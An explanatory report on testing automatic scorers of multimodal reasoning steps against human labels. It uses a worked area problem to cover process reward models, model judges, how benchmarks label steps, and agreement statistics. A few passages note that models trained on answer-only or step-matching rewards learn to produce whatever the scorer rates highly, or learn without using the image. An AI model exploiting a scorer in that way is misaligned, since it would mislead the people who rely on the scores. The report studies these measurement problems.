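# Validating scorers of multimodal step-by-step reasoning against human step labels

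## What a rationale scorer does and why it has to be tested

A multimodal model accepts images as well as text. When asked a question about a picture, it often writes out several steps before stating an answer, and these steps are its rationale. A scorer is any automatic procedure that grades a rationale or each of its steps. Some scorers compare the rationale with a solution that someone wrote or checked beforehand, while others use only the picture, the question and the rationale.

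People can grade small samples of rationales themselves. For *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) employed thirteen people for three days to label the steps of 2,866 solutions, which became the test set VisualProcessBench. But a training run that samples eight answers to each of 30,000 questions produces 240,000 rationales, too many to grade by hand, so researchers use automatic scorers. These scorers also make mistakes, so researchers run a meta-evaluation, in which people and the scorer grade the same sample of steps and the researchers measure how well the verdicts agree.

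### Why a right answer does not certify the reasoning

The easiest way to grade a model is to check only its final answer. Suppose a question asks for the area of a rectangle 6 units wide and 4 units high, with a 2 by 2 square missing from its top right corner. The reference chain, which is the solution prepared in advance, subtracts the area of the missing corner from that of the whole rectangle and gets 24 - 4 = 20. Another solver cuts the shape into two horizontal strips, 6 by 2 at the bottom and 4 by 2 at the top, and gets 12 + 8 = 20. This is a valid alternative chain, meaning a sound rationale that takes a different route from the reference. A model that overlooks the missing corner and misreads the figure as a 5 by 4 rectangle also gets 20. A grader who checks only the answer gives all three chains full marks.

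*Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) reports a case in which the open-weight model LLaVA-v1.6-7B was asked which of three game consoles in a photograph was the smallest. The model correctly chose the middle one, but its rationale described that console as larger than the others.

*RPTS* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) examines how often models reach right answers through poor reasoning. It has 390 short problems in which a model uses pictures and written clues to agree or disagree with a statement, so random guessing would be right half the time. Wang and Zhang scored each reasoning step between 0 and 1, mostly with GPT-4 as the grader, and then stopped counting right answers whose weighted average score fell below 0.5. On the English problems, this reduced LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 62% to 32%, but GPT-4o's only from 86% to 84%. All of these models are old by now, and the problem may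 have faded.

Newer results make that doubtful. In *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) gave models 209 picture puzzles and asked each model to describe the picture, as if to someone who could not see it, before reasoning and answering. A judge model then compared each description with a verified one. Their percentages imply that 27 of the 190 right answers from Claude Opus 5, and 28 of the 184 from GPT-5.6 Sol, came with a description that failed the check. The researchers warn that a failed description may have been adequate and that a model may have used a detail it left out, so these are not counts of lucky answers. Still, for about one right answer in seven, the model's description gave no good reason to trust the answer.

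A model can sometimes answer a question about an image correctly without seeing the image. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested three models on its questions without the images. When the task was to count the visible floors in a block structure, all three models answered "3" every time and scored 43%.

### Misreading the picture

A model can misread a text problem too, but the scorer has the same words and can check each step against them. When a problem includes an image, the model must also turn shapes into statements, and a wrong statement can enter the rationale with nothing in the text to reveal it. For example, "The figure is a 5 by 4 rectangle, so the area is 20" contains no error of logic or arithmetic, so if the description is wrong, a scorer can find the mistake only by checking the figure.

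*Lost in Perception* (2026) distinguishes perception errors, where a model misidentifies what is in a diagram, how its parts are arranged or which concepts it depicts, from reasoning errors, where it goes wrong in combining those elements or calculating with them. The paper also traces how, in physics and geometry problems, a wrongly identified element leads to a wrong explanation and then to a wrong quantity. In the area problem, the misreading happens to lead to the right quantity, so checking the answer cannot detect it.

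Models also tend to leave their misreadings uncorrected. In the block-structure study, researchers examined reasoning traces by hand and found visual misinterpretations in 42 of the 44 annotated traces that ended in a wrong answer. Models often kept reasoning from the first misreading. The audit was small and exploratory and used tasks chosen for their spatial difficulty, so the proportion should not be applied to charts or photographs.

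Wang and Zhang offer a second kind of evidence. On the English problems, GPT-4o's conclusions from pictures scored 0.72 on average and its conclusions from written clues scored 0.88, and every other model showed a gap in the same direction. However, they graded the picture-based conclusions by similarity to a known correct statement and the text-based ones by using a language model to assess their logic. Part of the gap may come from this difference in grading, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

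A scorer that works from the image can misread it in the same way as the model it is grading. It would then accept the 5 by 4 rectangle and might fault the two sound chains for mentioning a corner or a second strip.

### How different scorers grade the area problem

A reference-based scorer grades a rationale by how well it matches one or more reference chains. The simplest version counts matching results. The reference contains 24, 4 and 20, so a rationale that follows it matches all three. The strip solution produces 12, 8 and 20, so it matches only the 20, as does the misread solution.

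The ranking gets worse if the scorer uses an F1 score, which combines recall (the share of reference results that the rationale contains) with precision (the share of the rationale's own results that match). The strip solution has a recall of 1/3, a precision of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.33. The misread solution has the same recall, but its only calculated result matches, so its precision is 1 and its F1 is 0.50. The faulty misread solution scores higher than the sound strip solution because it contains fewer results that could fail to match.

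Working scorers match sentences rather than bare numbers. Barrios and Jin use a sentence encoder, a model that turns each sentence into a vector, and count two steps as a match when their vectors are similar enough. This could give the strip solution a higher score by wrongly matching "the bottom strip has an area of 12" with "the whole rectangle has an area of 24", which is worded similarly but states a different fact. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MME-CoT*, instead prompt GPT-4o to decide whether each key step of the reference occurs in the rationale. They also ask annotators to write down every possible method for a problem, and they score the rationale against the one that fits best. The strip solution then gets three out of three if an annotator listed the strip method, but stays at one if nobody did. Barrios and Jin acknowledge that their references may not capture all valid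 paths either.

A reference-free scorer grades the steps from the image, the question and the rationale, without a reference chain. One kind is the process reward model (PRM), which is trained to score each reasoning step. The PRM of Wang and colleagues receives the image, the question and the first step, then each further step in turn. A step's score is the probability that the PRM assigns to "+" (correct) rather than "-", and the rationale's score is the average over all steps. Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to each sound step and 0.1 to the misreading. The reference chain and the strips both average 0.9, while the misread solution, with one bad step and one correct multiplication, averages 0.5.

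That outcome depends on whether the PRM has learned to penalise misreadings, and it may not have learned this from its training labels. Wang and colleagues generated those labels automatically. A model wrote sixteen continuations from each step, and the step counted as correct if at least one reached the right answer. Nearly every continuation from "the figure is a 5 by 4 rectangle" reaches 20, so this procedure would label the misreading correct. Such coincidences are rare when the answer is a free number but much more common with multiple choice, where sixteen blind guesses among four options include the right one about 99% of the time. Although continuations are not blind guesses, and the PRM got worse when the researchers tried a stricter threshold, the rule is still lenient.

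The other common reference-free scorer is the model judge, a general multimodal model prompted to grade steps. It needs no special training. A judge that reads the notch correctly would pass both sound chains and reject the chain that misreads it. But when Wang and colleagues prompted open-source models to grade steps, most of the models labelled most steps as correct. A judge that does this would pass all three chains.

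The table puts the grades side by side, with the invented PRM scores from above.

| Solution | Reference results matched | PRM that reads the figure correctly | Lenient model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole minus corner (24, 4, 20) | 3 of 3 | 0.9 | passes every step |
| Two strips (12, 8, 20) | 1 of 3 | 0.9 | passes every step |
| Misread as 5 by 4 (20) | 1 of 3 | 0.5 | passes every step |

Many judge prompts are hybrids that include the correct final answer but no worked solution. They are still reference-free, because a final answer alone is not a reasoning chain. In *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026), the judge receives the question, the model's output and the correct answer, and decides whether the output contains a perception error. In *Seeing with You* (2026), the judge has to explain why a response differs from the correct answer, which does not cover a misreading that still reaches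 the correct answer of 20.

Jiang and colleagues object that judges given only the final answer check whether a step is valid but not whether it helps, and that on hard visual questions these judges may be unable to solve the problem they are marking. The second objection is stronger, but a full reference chain is not the only remedy. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave their judge a verified description of the picture that left out the rule and the answer. For the area problem, a description that mentioned the missing corner would let the judge catch the misreading without penalizing the strip solution.

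### What people use the scores for

Reporting seems to be the least demanding use. Researchers run a set of models on a benchmark and publish the average grade of their rationales next to their accuracy. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) reports the share of perception steps that a judge found unfaithful to the image, separately from final-answer accuracy. Models can rank differently on the two measures. Among the twenty models that Barrios and Jin tested, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy but ranked eighth on step matching. Whether that reflects poorer reasoning depends on the scorer. If the reference solution subtracts corners from a shape, a model that habitually cuts shapes into strips would score lower on step matching than one that subtracts corners, even if both reason equally well.

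A scorer can also choose among answers. In best-of-N selection, a model, here called the policy, produces N answers to the same question, and the system keeps the one the scorer ranks highest. The policy does not change. With N set to eight, the PRM of Wang and colleagues raised the average result of InternVL2.5-8B on seven benchmarks from 32.8 to 41.2. Only the ranking within each set of candidates matters. If the three area solutions were the candidates, ranking the misread one first would not lower accuracy, because all three give the answer 20. A scorer lowers accuracy when it ranks a rationale with a wrong answer above one with the right answer.

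The third use is as a reward in training, which changes the policy. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to one question, and each answer gets a reward. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If all the rewards are equal, the policy learns nothing from them. In *ViCARD* (2026), a GRPO model failed all eight attempts on 353 questions (22% of the set), so the answer-based training signal was zero on each of them.

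If the reward depends only on the answer, the solution with the misread rectangle gets the same reward as the sound ones. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) points out that such rewards can reinforce correct answers that a model reached from language patterns without relying on the image. In an experiment in *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), much of what models learned from answer rewards did not require seeing the images. The researchers trained models on geometry problems with every picture replaced by a grey canvas, then tested them with the real pictures. The 3-billion-parameter model made about half the gain that training with real images gave, and the 7-billion-parameter model made nearly four fifths.

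This is the argument for rewarding steps, as Barrios and Jin do. They use step matching as a benchmark measure and, with a simpler similarity test, as part of a GRPO reward. But a policy trained on a reward learns to produce whatever the scorer rates highly. With plain result matching, it would learn to subtract corners and to stop cutting strips.

The same rate of agreement with human step labels can have different consequences in each of these uses. Suppose a scorer agrees with people on nine steps out of ten, and all its errors fall on sound solutions that take an unusual route. In a benchmark, it would underrate models that favour such routes. In best-of-N selection, the errors might do no harm, as long as some candidate reached the same answer in the usual way. As a training reward, the scorer would teach the policy to stop using those routes.

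## What a human step label records

Suppose a model misreads a number in a chart and then correctly adds it to another number. One annotator might mark the addition correct because the arithmetic is right, while another might mark it incorrect because the result is useless. They disagree because they are following different rules, not because either was careless.

Each dataset needs rules for how to divide a rationale into steps, whether to stop labelling at the first error, what to do with steps that contain no reasoning, and how much of the correct solution to show annotators. A scorer's agreement with the labels is therefore agreement with one definition of a correct step, and the same scorer can look better or worse under another.

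### The labels in VisualProcessBench

Wang and colleagues took the questions for VisualProcessBench from five existing benchmarks. Four cover mathematics: MathVerse (1,026 samples), MathVision (712), DynaMath (570) and WeMath (291). The other 267 samples came from MMMU, which covers college subjects. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QvQ-72B-Preview wrote between 825 and 870 rationales each, and InternVL2.5-78B wrote the remaining 306. All four models date from 2024, so the dataset tests whether a scorer can find the kinds of mistakes that models made then.

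The thirteen annotators all had at least a university degree. They saw the picture, the question, the correct final answer and the rationale, and they marked each step correct, incorrect or neutral. A neutral step contains no reasoning or adds no information, such as "Let me help you find the range of the sales numbers." The annotators marked 16,585 of the 26,950 steps correct (62%), 7,691 incorrect (29%) and 2,674 neutral (10%). The researchers leave out neutral steps when they score a model, so an opening remark affects the score only if it is marked correct or incorrect.

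The work took 39 person-days at about $37 each, or roughly five cents per label. Each annotator labelled about 690 steps a day on average. In an eight-hour day, that is around 42 seconds per step, including the time to study the picture and understand the problem. Annotators could skip questions they did not understand, which prevented some guessing. But if the skipped questions were dropped from the dataset, the remaining ones would be easier to judge than a typical question.

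To check the labels, the researchers divided the dataset into ten parts of about 300 rationales and reviewed about 10% of each. If they found errors, they sent the whole part back for relabelling. A sample of 30 can easily miss occasional mistakes. Even if reviewers recognise every mistake they see, a part in which 5% of the rationales contain a wrong label would pass about one time in five, and a part in which 2% do would pass more than half the time.

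Measuring how often two annotators disagree requires a second person to label the same steps without seeing the first person's labels. Reviewing finished labels does not measure this, and the March 2025 version of the paper gives no coefficient for agreement between annotators. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a scorer that departs from the labels on, say, 15% of steps is about as reliable as another annotator or much worse.

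At least one of the paper's printed examples appears to be mislabelled. The question asks for the range of house sales in eight cities, which a table lists as running from 81 to 97. The rationale defines the range as the largest value minus the smallest, identifies those values as 97 and 81, and gets 16. Every one of these steps is printed with the label "incorrect", which no sensible labelling rule would explain. One example is not enough to estimate an error rate.

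### Where one step ends and the next begins

Models do not always write in clear steps, so the text has to be divided before anyone can label it. In *ProJudge*, Ai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of science problems called ProJudgeBench and used a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to divide the text, with instructions not to change it. When the model did change something, such as the final answer, they divided the rationale by hand.

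*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also used a language model, DeepSeek V3.2, to split rationales into steps. The dataset grades reasoning about sound recordings, so it cannot test how well a scorer reads pictures, but its labelling rules are unusually explicit. They asked for 5 to 12 steps in most rationales, told the model to keep related bullet points together, and discouraged steps shorter than about 80 characters.

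Steps differ greatly in size between benchmarks. A rationale has an average of 20.8 steps in ProJudgeBench, 9.4 in VisualProcessBench and 6.1 in AudioProcessBench. Some of the difference must come from the problems and from how much the models wrote, but the instructions for dividing the text into steps also matter. Wang and colleagues describe no such instructions for VisualProcessBench.

How a rationale is divided into steps affects the labels because each step gets only one. In the rationale that misreads the notched figure, "The figure is a 5 by 4 rectangle, so its area is 5 × 4 = 20" might be a single step. An annotator who notices the misreading will mark that step incorrect. If the description and the multiplication are separate steps, the annotator has to decide whether the multiplication is also wrong.

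Dividing rationales into finer steps also gives long rationales more weight when researchers pool all the steps. The longest case in ProJudgeBench has 470 steps, so a scorer that judged it badly would lose as much agreement as one that judged 22 or 23 average cases badly.

### Steps that follow a mistake

Annotators can avoid judging later steps by stopping at the first error. ProcessBench, a text-only benchmark of mathematical reasoning, tests only whether a model can find the earliest faulty step. In the misread rectangle example, that step is the description of the figure, so annotators don't have to decide whether the multiplication after it is correct.

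Wang and colleagues labeled every step because newer models sometimes correct their own mistakes. In one of their examples, a model reaches a wrong answer, reconsiders it and then finds the right one. Labels that stopped at the first error would leave out the correction. Ai and colleagues also label every step, but they do so because a rationale often contains several errors of different kinds and they want judges to find them all.

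Annotators who label every step need a rule for steps that inherit an earlier error. Wang and colleagues do not state one, and their annotators marked some of these steps correct and others incorrect. In one problem, the solver has to arrange the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 into two numbers with the largest possible sum. The model chooses 54 and 32, but 52 and 43 give a larger sum. The annotators marked that choice incorrect but marked the next step, 54 + 32 = 86, correct. In another problem, the model misreads where a curve crosses the horizontal axis and then compares the misread values with the roots of a second function. The annotators marked the comparison incorrect as well.

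The annotators may have judged only whether each step was true, which would explain both verdicts. The sum 54 + 32 = 86 is true whatever the question was, but the comparison repeats the misread values and so contains a false statement. The same reading fits a third example, in which the annotators marked a right final answer correct even though an earlier step was wrong. But the rule they worked from was unstated, so the thirteen annotators may not all have applied the same one.

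The overall pattern of errors also does not show whether annotators often mark steps incorrect for inheriting an earlier mistake. In VisualProcessBench, the share of incorrect steps is low for the first three steps of a rationale and then rises, until so few long rationales remain that the figures become erratic. Wang and colleagues suggest that problems needing more steps are harder, which could explain the rise. The share would also rise if annotators often marked inherited mistakes, because one early misreading would then make several later steps count as incorrect.

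Zhao and colleagues' rule is that a later step is incorrect if it treats an earlier error as fact and uses it to advance the reasoning, for example by ruling out an answer choice. The step is still correct if it merely restates the reasoning so far or abandons the mistake. An inherited error keeps the type of the original. If a model reports a dog barking when there is none and later uses the bark to choose an answer, both steps count as errors about whether a sound exists, even if the second step's logic is valid.

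The area problem shows how much the choice of rule can matter. In the table below, the answer in the misread solution is a separate step, so each rationale has three steps. The first column of verdicts shows the label each step gets when judged on its own. In the second, any step that builds on an error counts as incorrect.

| Step | Judged on its own | Inherited errors count |
|---|---|---|
| Whole minus corner: all three steps | correct | correct |
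| Two strips: all three steps | correct | correct |
| Misread: "The figure is a 5 by 4 rectangle" | incorrect | incorrect |
| Misread: "5 × 4 = 20" | correct | incorrect |
| Misread: "The area of the figure is 20" | correct | incorrect |

Under the first rule, eight of the nine steps are correct, and under the second, six are. A model judge that passes every step would agree with 89% of the labels under the first rule and 67% under the second. A stricter judge that rejected every step of the misread solution and passed the rest would agree with 78% under the first rule and 100% under the second. The choice of rule therefore determines which judge scores higher.

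Zhao and colleagues also instruct the models that draft the labels to count a false statement as an error only if a later step relies on it or it appears in the final answer. If a rationale for the area problem said that the grey figure was blue and never mentioned the colour again, the step would be labelled correct. This condition makes sense for finding out why a model reached its answer. But on that step, a scorer that correctly marked the colour as wrong would agree less with the label than one that ignored the picture.

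### What annotators see before they judge

Annotators who cannot solve a problem will struggle to grade someone else's solution to it. Wang and colleagues gave their annotators the final answer. Ai and colleagues provided a full reference solution so that annotators could understand a correct approach before judging the models' work.

ProJudgeBench has 400 problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, some from school courses and others from competitions, with and without images. Each problem has rationales from five of ten models. Six experts with at least undergraduate-level knowledge passed an examination, completed a tutorial and then judged each step correct or wrong, with no neutral label. For each step they judged wrong, they also chose one of seven error types and explained the cause.

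The finished dataset has 2,400 cases and 50,118 step labels, but annotators probably did not assign all of the labels. Five rationales for each of 400 problems make 2,000 cases. The researchers also collected a correct solution to each problem and labeled every step in it "correct", which would account for the other 400. If so, a sixth of the cases test whether a judge accepts a solution that the researchers had assumed was correct.

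Seeing a reference may also influence the verdicts, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. Suppose the reference gives the area of the whole rectangle as 24 and the area of the missing corner as 4, and the next rationale begins with 12, the area of the bottom strip. A careful annotator will look at the figure and see where the 12 comes from, but someone in a hurry may mark the step incorrect because 12 is not in the reference. ProJudgeBench's definition of a reasoning error includes gaps in the logical flow, and an unfamiliar route can easily seem to have one. Anchoring can also make annotators too lenient, since they may accept a step that closely resembles the reference without checking it properly.

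A final answer gives annotators less to imitate, but it can still influence them. All three solutions to the area problem end in 20, so an annotator who sees the expected number may not check the description against the figure. If the answer is wrong, the annotator may search every step for an error.

Anchoring is a particular problem when researchers test reference-based scorers. Suppose the annotators and the scorer both use the subtraction method as their reference, and both reject the two-strip solution. The scorer then appears to agree with human judgement, but the agreement comes from the shared reference and is not evidence that the solution is wrong. Annotators with a different reference might have accepted it.

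Researchers could measure how much the reference affects the labels by giving two groups of annotators the same rationales and showing the reference to only one group. If that group rejected more of the sound solutions that take another route, the difference would measure the effect. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ai and colleagues report such a comparison, so the size of the effect in their datasets is unknown. It may be small, especially if the experts solve the problems themselves before grading.

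Zhao and colleagues showed the answer to the human reviewers but, to limit its influence, told them not to infer evidence from it that the recording did not support. They gave a similar warning to the models that drafted the labels. The precaution is sensible, but people cannot always ignore what they have just read.

Ai and colleagues did more than Wang and colleagues to check consistency. They had a random sample of rationales labelled twice to measure agreement between annotators, but they do not publish the agreement figure. They sent serious discrepancies back for relabelling, looked for contradictions, such as a step marked correct but assigned an error type, and held regular meetings about difficult cases. They also kept updating the written guidelines during labelling, so the earliest labels follow an older version unless annotators revised them.

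The judges that Ai and colleagues test get less help than the experts did. They receive the final answer but no worked solution, with instructions to solve the problem first and ignore differences in wording or order. When a judge and an expert disagree, the judge may have missed an error that the experts' reference solution made obvious, or the reference may have led the expert to reject a valid step, and the label alone doesn't show which happened.

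### Planted errors and labels drafted by models

Researchers can reduce the amount of human judging by planting errors in correct solutions and recording which steps they changed. PRMBench, a text-only benchmark with 6,216 cases, contains errors synthesised from an earlier collection of human-labelled solutions. MPBench is multimodal and has 9,745 cases, and Zhao and colleagues classify its annotation as a mixture of synthetic and human.

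Ai and colleagues describe the method in detail because they used it for part of ProJudge-173k, a separate dataset for training judges. They took 8,000 science problems with correct solutions and asked GPT-4o to write three to five faulty versions of each solution, with realistic mistakes. They also asked it to mark every step correct or incorrect and name the type of each error. The labels are cheap and fairly reliable because GPT-4o introduced the errors itself. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may differ from the ones models make when trying to solve a problem.

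A planted-error label records where someone edited a solution, which is not always where a reader would find a fault. Suppose an editor changes the upper strip in the area problem from 4 by 2 to 4 by 3, so its area becomes 12 and the total becomes 24. This one edit makes three statements false. The rule for inherited errors determines whether the last two count as incorrect. The edit may also be easier to spot than a natural misreading, especially if the surrounding text still describes the original figure.

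The errors in AudioProcessBench occur naturally, but models draft the labels. Zhao and colleagues collected 3,872 rationales from six models and had Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus label the steps independently. They chose models from different families to make shared blind spots less likely. Members of the research team then reviewed the drafts, adjusting their effort to how closely the two models agreed.

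When the models agreed on everything, the team checked only a random sample of 200 rationales. Two people reviewed these independently and agreed with each other on over 95% of error positions and over 85% of error types. This is evidence that people can apply the rules consistently, at least to easy cases. But these figures don't show how often the reviewers would have overturned the models' labels. Models from different families can make the same mistake, and outside the sample nobody would have caught it.

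When the models disagreed, two people labelled the rationale from scratch, and a third decided if they could not agree. The team discarded rationales on which all three differed. They also removed some of the most disputed ones beforehand because the reasoning, the division into steps or the drafted labels were poor. Both exclusions make the remaining labels more trustworthy but also remove cases where it was hard to say what a correct step was. A scorer will probably agree with people less often on new rationales than on this filtered set.

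The table compares the three datasets whose rules the researchers describe in most detail.

| | VisualProcessBench | ProJudgeBench | AudioProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division into steps | no stated method | language model, some by hand | language model |
| Labellers | 13 annotators | 6 experts | 2 models, then the research team |
| Help with the problem | final answer | reference solution | final answer |
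| Neutral label | yes | no | no |
| Inherited errors | no stated rule | no stated rule | incorrect if the step builds on the error |
| Steps marked incorrect | 29% | 22% | 41% |

The bottom row is not a ranking of how well models reason, because the datasets differ in their questions and in the models that answered them, and the rules in the other rows also change how many steps count as incorrect.

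### What caused the incorrect steps

A label of "incorrect" does not distinguish perception errors from reasoning errors. This matters when testing scorers, because a scorer that interprets images poorly may still detect arithmetic errors. In *Grounding the Score*, a different team (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tried to find the cause of every incorrect step in VisualProcessBench.

Gemini 2.5 Pro received the problem, the image, the full rationale and the position of the incorrect step, and classified the error under one of five causes: misreading the image, faulty logic, a calculation error, missing knowledge or an incomplete step. It also classified each image misreading by whether the rationale got the structure, a value or an object wrong. Human annotators then reviewed a subset of these classifications and corrected the mistakes they found. Misreading the image was the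 most common cause.

*Grounding the Score* overstates the human review when it calls the final distribution human-verified, because people reviewed only a subset. Most of the evidence comes from Gemini's choices, and Gemini may misread the pictures too. When the researchers had Gemini judge the steps, it reached a macro F1 of 67 against the human labels, compared with about 50 for random guessing. Explaining a known error is easier than finding one, so Gemini's attributions may well be better than this score suggests, but they need a fuller check.

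The count also depends on how Gemini classified errors inherited from earlier steps. In the example with the misread curve, the annotators marked three steps incorrect: the reading, the comparison and the final answer. If Gemini classified each error by its original cause, it counted three visual errors. If it classified each step separately, it may have counted one visual error and two logical ones. A large proportion of visual errors could therefore mean that models often misread pictures, or that a few early misreadings caused errors in many later steps.

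The order of error types is different in ProJudgeBench, where human experts chose the types. Ai and colleagues found that reasoning errors were the most common, especially in competition problems, followed by visual and calculation errors. The other types were missing knowledge, misunderstood questions and failure to provide a solution, and the experts recorded numerical and algebraic calculation errors separately. These results are compatible with those for VisualProcessBench, since ProJudgeBench includes problems without any image and many that require long derivations. However, a scorer that is poor at interpreting images could do fairly well on ProJudgeBench and still miss many of the errors in VisualProcessBench.

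## What agreement statistics measure

A judge that marks every step as correct without looking at the image agrees with VisualProcessBench's annotators on more than two-thirds of the steps. Raw agreement is therefore a poor guide to whether a scorer can find mistakes, and researchers also use several other statistics.

The worked examples here use the 24,276 non-neutral steps of VisualProcessBench, of which Wang and colleagues' annotators marked 68.3% correct and 31.7% incorrect. A scorer's verdicts divide these steps into four groups:

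| | Scorer passes the step | Scorer rejects the step |
|---|---|---|
| People marked it correct | a | b |
| People marked it incorrect | c | d |

### Raw agreement and F1 scores

Raw agreement is the share of steps on which the scorer and the label give the same verdict:

raw agreement = (a + d) / (a + b + c + d)

The judge that passes everything has 68.3% raw agreement and has found no errors.

An F1 score tells how well the scorer picks out steps of one kind. For incorrect steps, precision is the share of rejected steps that people also marked incorrect, d / (b + d), and recall is the share of incorrect steps that the scorer rejected, d / (c + d). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. There is one F1 score for each class, and macro F1 is their plain average:

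F1 for correct steps = 2a / (2a + b + c)

F1 for incorrect steps = 2d / (2d + b + c)

A judge that marks every step correct gets an F1 of 81.2 on correct steps and 0 on incorrect ones, so its macro F1 is 40.6. Wang and colleagues chose macro F1 so that a high score on the larger class would not obscure a low score on the smaller one.

They list random guessing at 50.0, but the score depends on how often the guesser passes a step. Passing each step with a probability of 50% gets 57.7 for correct steps and 38.8 for incorrect steps, which average to 48.3. Randomly passing 68.3% of steps, the annotators' own rate, gets 50.0, the highest expected score for any rate of blind guessing. The difference is small, but InternVL2.5-26B, one of the models they tested, scored between the two at 49.2.

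For InternVL2.5-8B, Wang and colleagues report F1 scores of 76.8 for correct steps and 19.2 for incorrect steps, which are enough to recover raw agreement. Let e be the share of steps on which model and label disagree. Rearranging the F1 formulas gives e × 0.768 / (2 × 0.232) = 1.655e for the share of steps that are correct according to both, and e × 0.192 / (2 × 0.808) = 0.119e for the share that are incorrect according to both. These two shares and e must add up to 1, so e = 1 / 2.774 = 0.36, and raw agreement is about 64%. The total numbers of correct and incorrect labels then determine how the disagreements split between steps that only the model marks correct and steps that only the label marks correct.

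| | InternVL2.5-8B passes | InternVL2.5-8B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| People marked it correct | 14,485 | 2,100 |
| People marked it incorrect | 6,651 | 1,040 |

The model rejected 13.5% of the incorrect steps and 12.7% of the correct ones, so its rejections were almost unrelated to the labels. These figures are approximate because Wang and colleagues average their scores over the five source benchmarks, and an average of F1 scores is not the same as the F1 score of all the steps together.

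### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between two labellers with what they would reach if each kept the same overall frequencies but gave verdicts independently:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of steps labelled correct times the share passed, plus the share labelled incorrect times the share rejected. InternVL2.5-8B passed 87.1% of steps, so its chance agreement is 0.683 × 0.871 + 0.317 × 0.129 = 0.636. Its observed agreement is 0.640, which gives a kappa of about 0.01. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of exactly 0, since its observed agreement and chance agreement are both 68.3%.

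Krippendorff's alpha answers a similar question but allows any number of annotators, gaps in the labels and graded scales:

alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For unordered labels, observed disagreement is the share of same-step label pairs that differ, with each step weighted by how many labels it has. Expected disagreement is the share of pairs that would differ if they were drawn at random from all the labels, regardless of step. On a graded scale, a wider gap between two labels counts as a larger disagreement.

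Alpha pools everyone's labels, while kappa keeps each labeller's frequencies separate. This lowers alpha for a scorer that uses "correct" too often. If we treat the judge that passes everything as a second annotator, 84.2% of the pooled labels are "correct", and pairs drawn at random from the pool would differ 26.7% of the time. The actual pairs differ 31.7% of the time, so alpha is -0.19.

| Judge | Raw agreement | Macro F1 | Kappa | Alpha |
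|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every step | 68.3% | 40.6 | 0 | -0.19 |
| InternVL2.5-8B (approximate) | 64.0% | 48.0 | 0.01 | -0.04 |
| Passes 68.3% of steps at random | 56.7% | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 50.0% | 48.3 | 0 | -0.03 |

None of the four can tell a sound step from a faulty one, yet their raw agreement ranges from 50% to 68%.

*MM-CoT* (2025), a benchmark of visual reasoning chains, reports both alpha and Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators. Three experts checked 1,500 samples. They agreed most on whether an event was visible (kappa 0.86, alpha 0.87) and least on whether one event followed from another (kappa 0.79, alpha 0.81). With this many labels, the two coefficients would be practically identical if all three experts had given every sample a yes-or-no label. The gaps suggest missing labels or a graded scale, though neither would change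 these results much.

Kappa also depends on how common incorrect steps are. A scorer that passes 80% of correct steps and rejects 80% of incorrect ones has a kappa of 0.60 on a dataset where half the steps are incorrect and 0.56 with VisualProcessBench's proportions. Its kappa is 0.35 where only 10% are incorrect, as in the training set that Wang and colleagues labelled automatically. Its macro F1 also falls, from 80 to 66, when the share of incorrect steps drops from 50% to 10%. A scorer with a kappa of 0.5 on one benchmark and 0.4 on another may therefore pass correct steps and reject incorrect ones at the same rates on both.

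Some researchers set the chance level themselves. In *Seeing is not Enough* (2026), two people labelled 120 examples from a benchmark about the stages of visible processes. They agreed 86% of the time on average, and the paper converts this to a kappa of (0.86 - 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.72 because each image presents a choice between two neighbouring stages. But Cohen's formula calculates chance agreement from the annotators' labels. If each annotator had chosen the first of two options 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.68 and kappa would drop to 0.56. The 86% is also an average over several fields, some of which have more than two categories.

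By a common convention, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which studies how multimodal models' reasoning gives way under user pressure, uses these bands but treats them only as a convention. That seems right, because the bands don't account for how often errors occur or how well people agree on the task.

### How well people agree with each other

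Annotators make mistakes and read rules differently, so even an excellent scorer will not match their labels perfectly. The best score one could reasonably expect is the human ceiling, which researchers usually estimate by having two people label the same steps independently.

Agreement between two people is only a rough guide to the highest agreement a scorer can reach. If each annotator gives the right verdict on 90% of steps and their mistakes are independent, two annotators agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of steps. A perfect scorer would agree with either of them on 90%, and with the majority verdict of three on 97%. A scorer can therefore agree with people more than they agree with each other, and its agreement will be higher with a majority verdict than with individuals.

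The results of *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring how agents solve reasoning tasks, fit this pattern. Three people sorted 60 passages of text into six types of step, such as planning and verification, without seeing the labels a model had given. They agreed with each other 63.2% of the time on average (kappa 0.47), while the model agreed with them 76.0% of the time (0.64). These two figures can be compared fairly because both are averages over pairs of labellers. The model matched the majority label, where there was one, 90.9% of the time (0.87). On a separate set of passages, agreement was about the same for the model with people (67.2%) as between people (67.7%). The labels record what a step does, not whether it is correct, so these figures don't set an upper limit for the scorers in this report.

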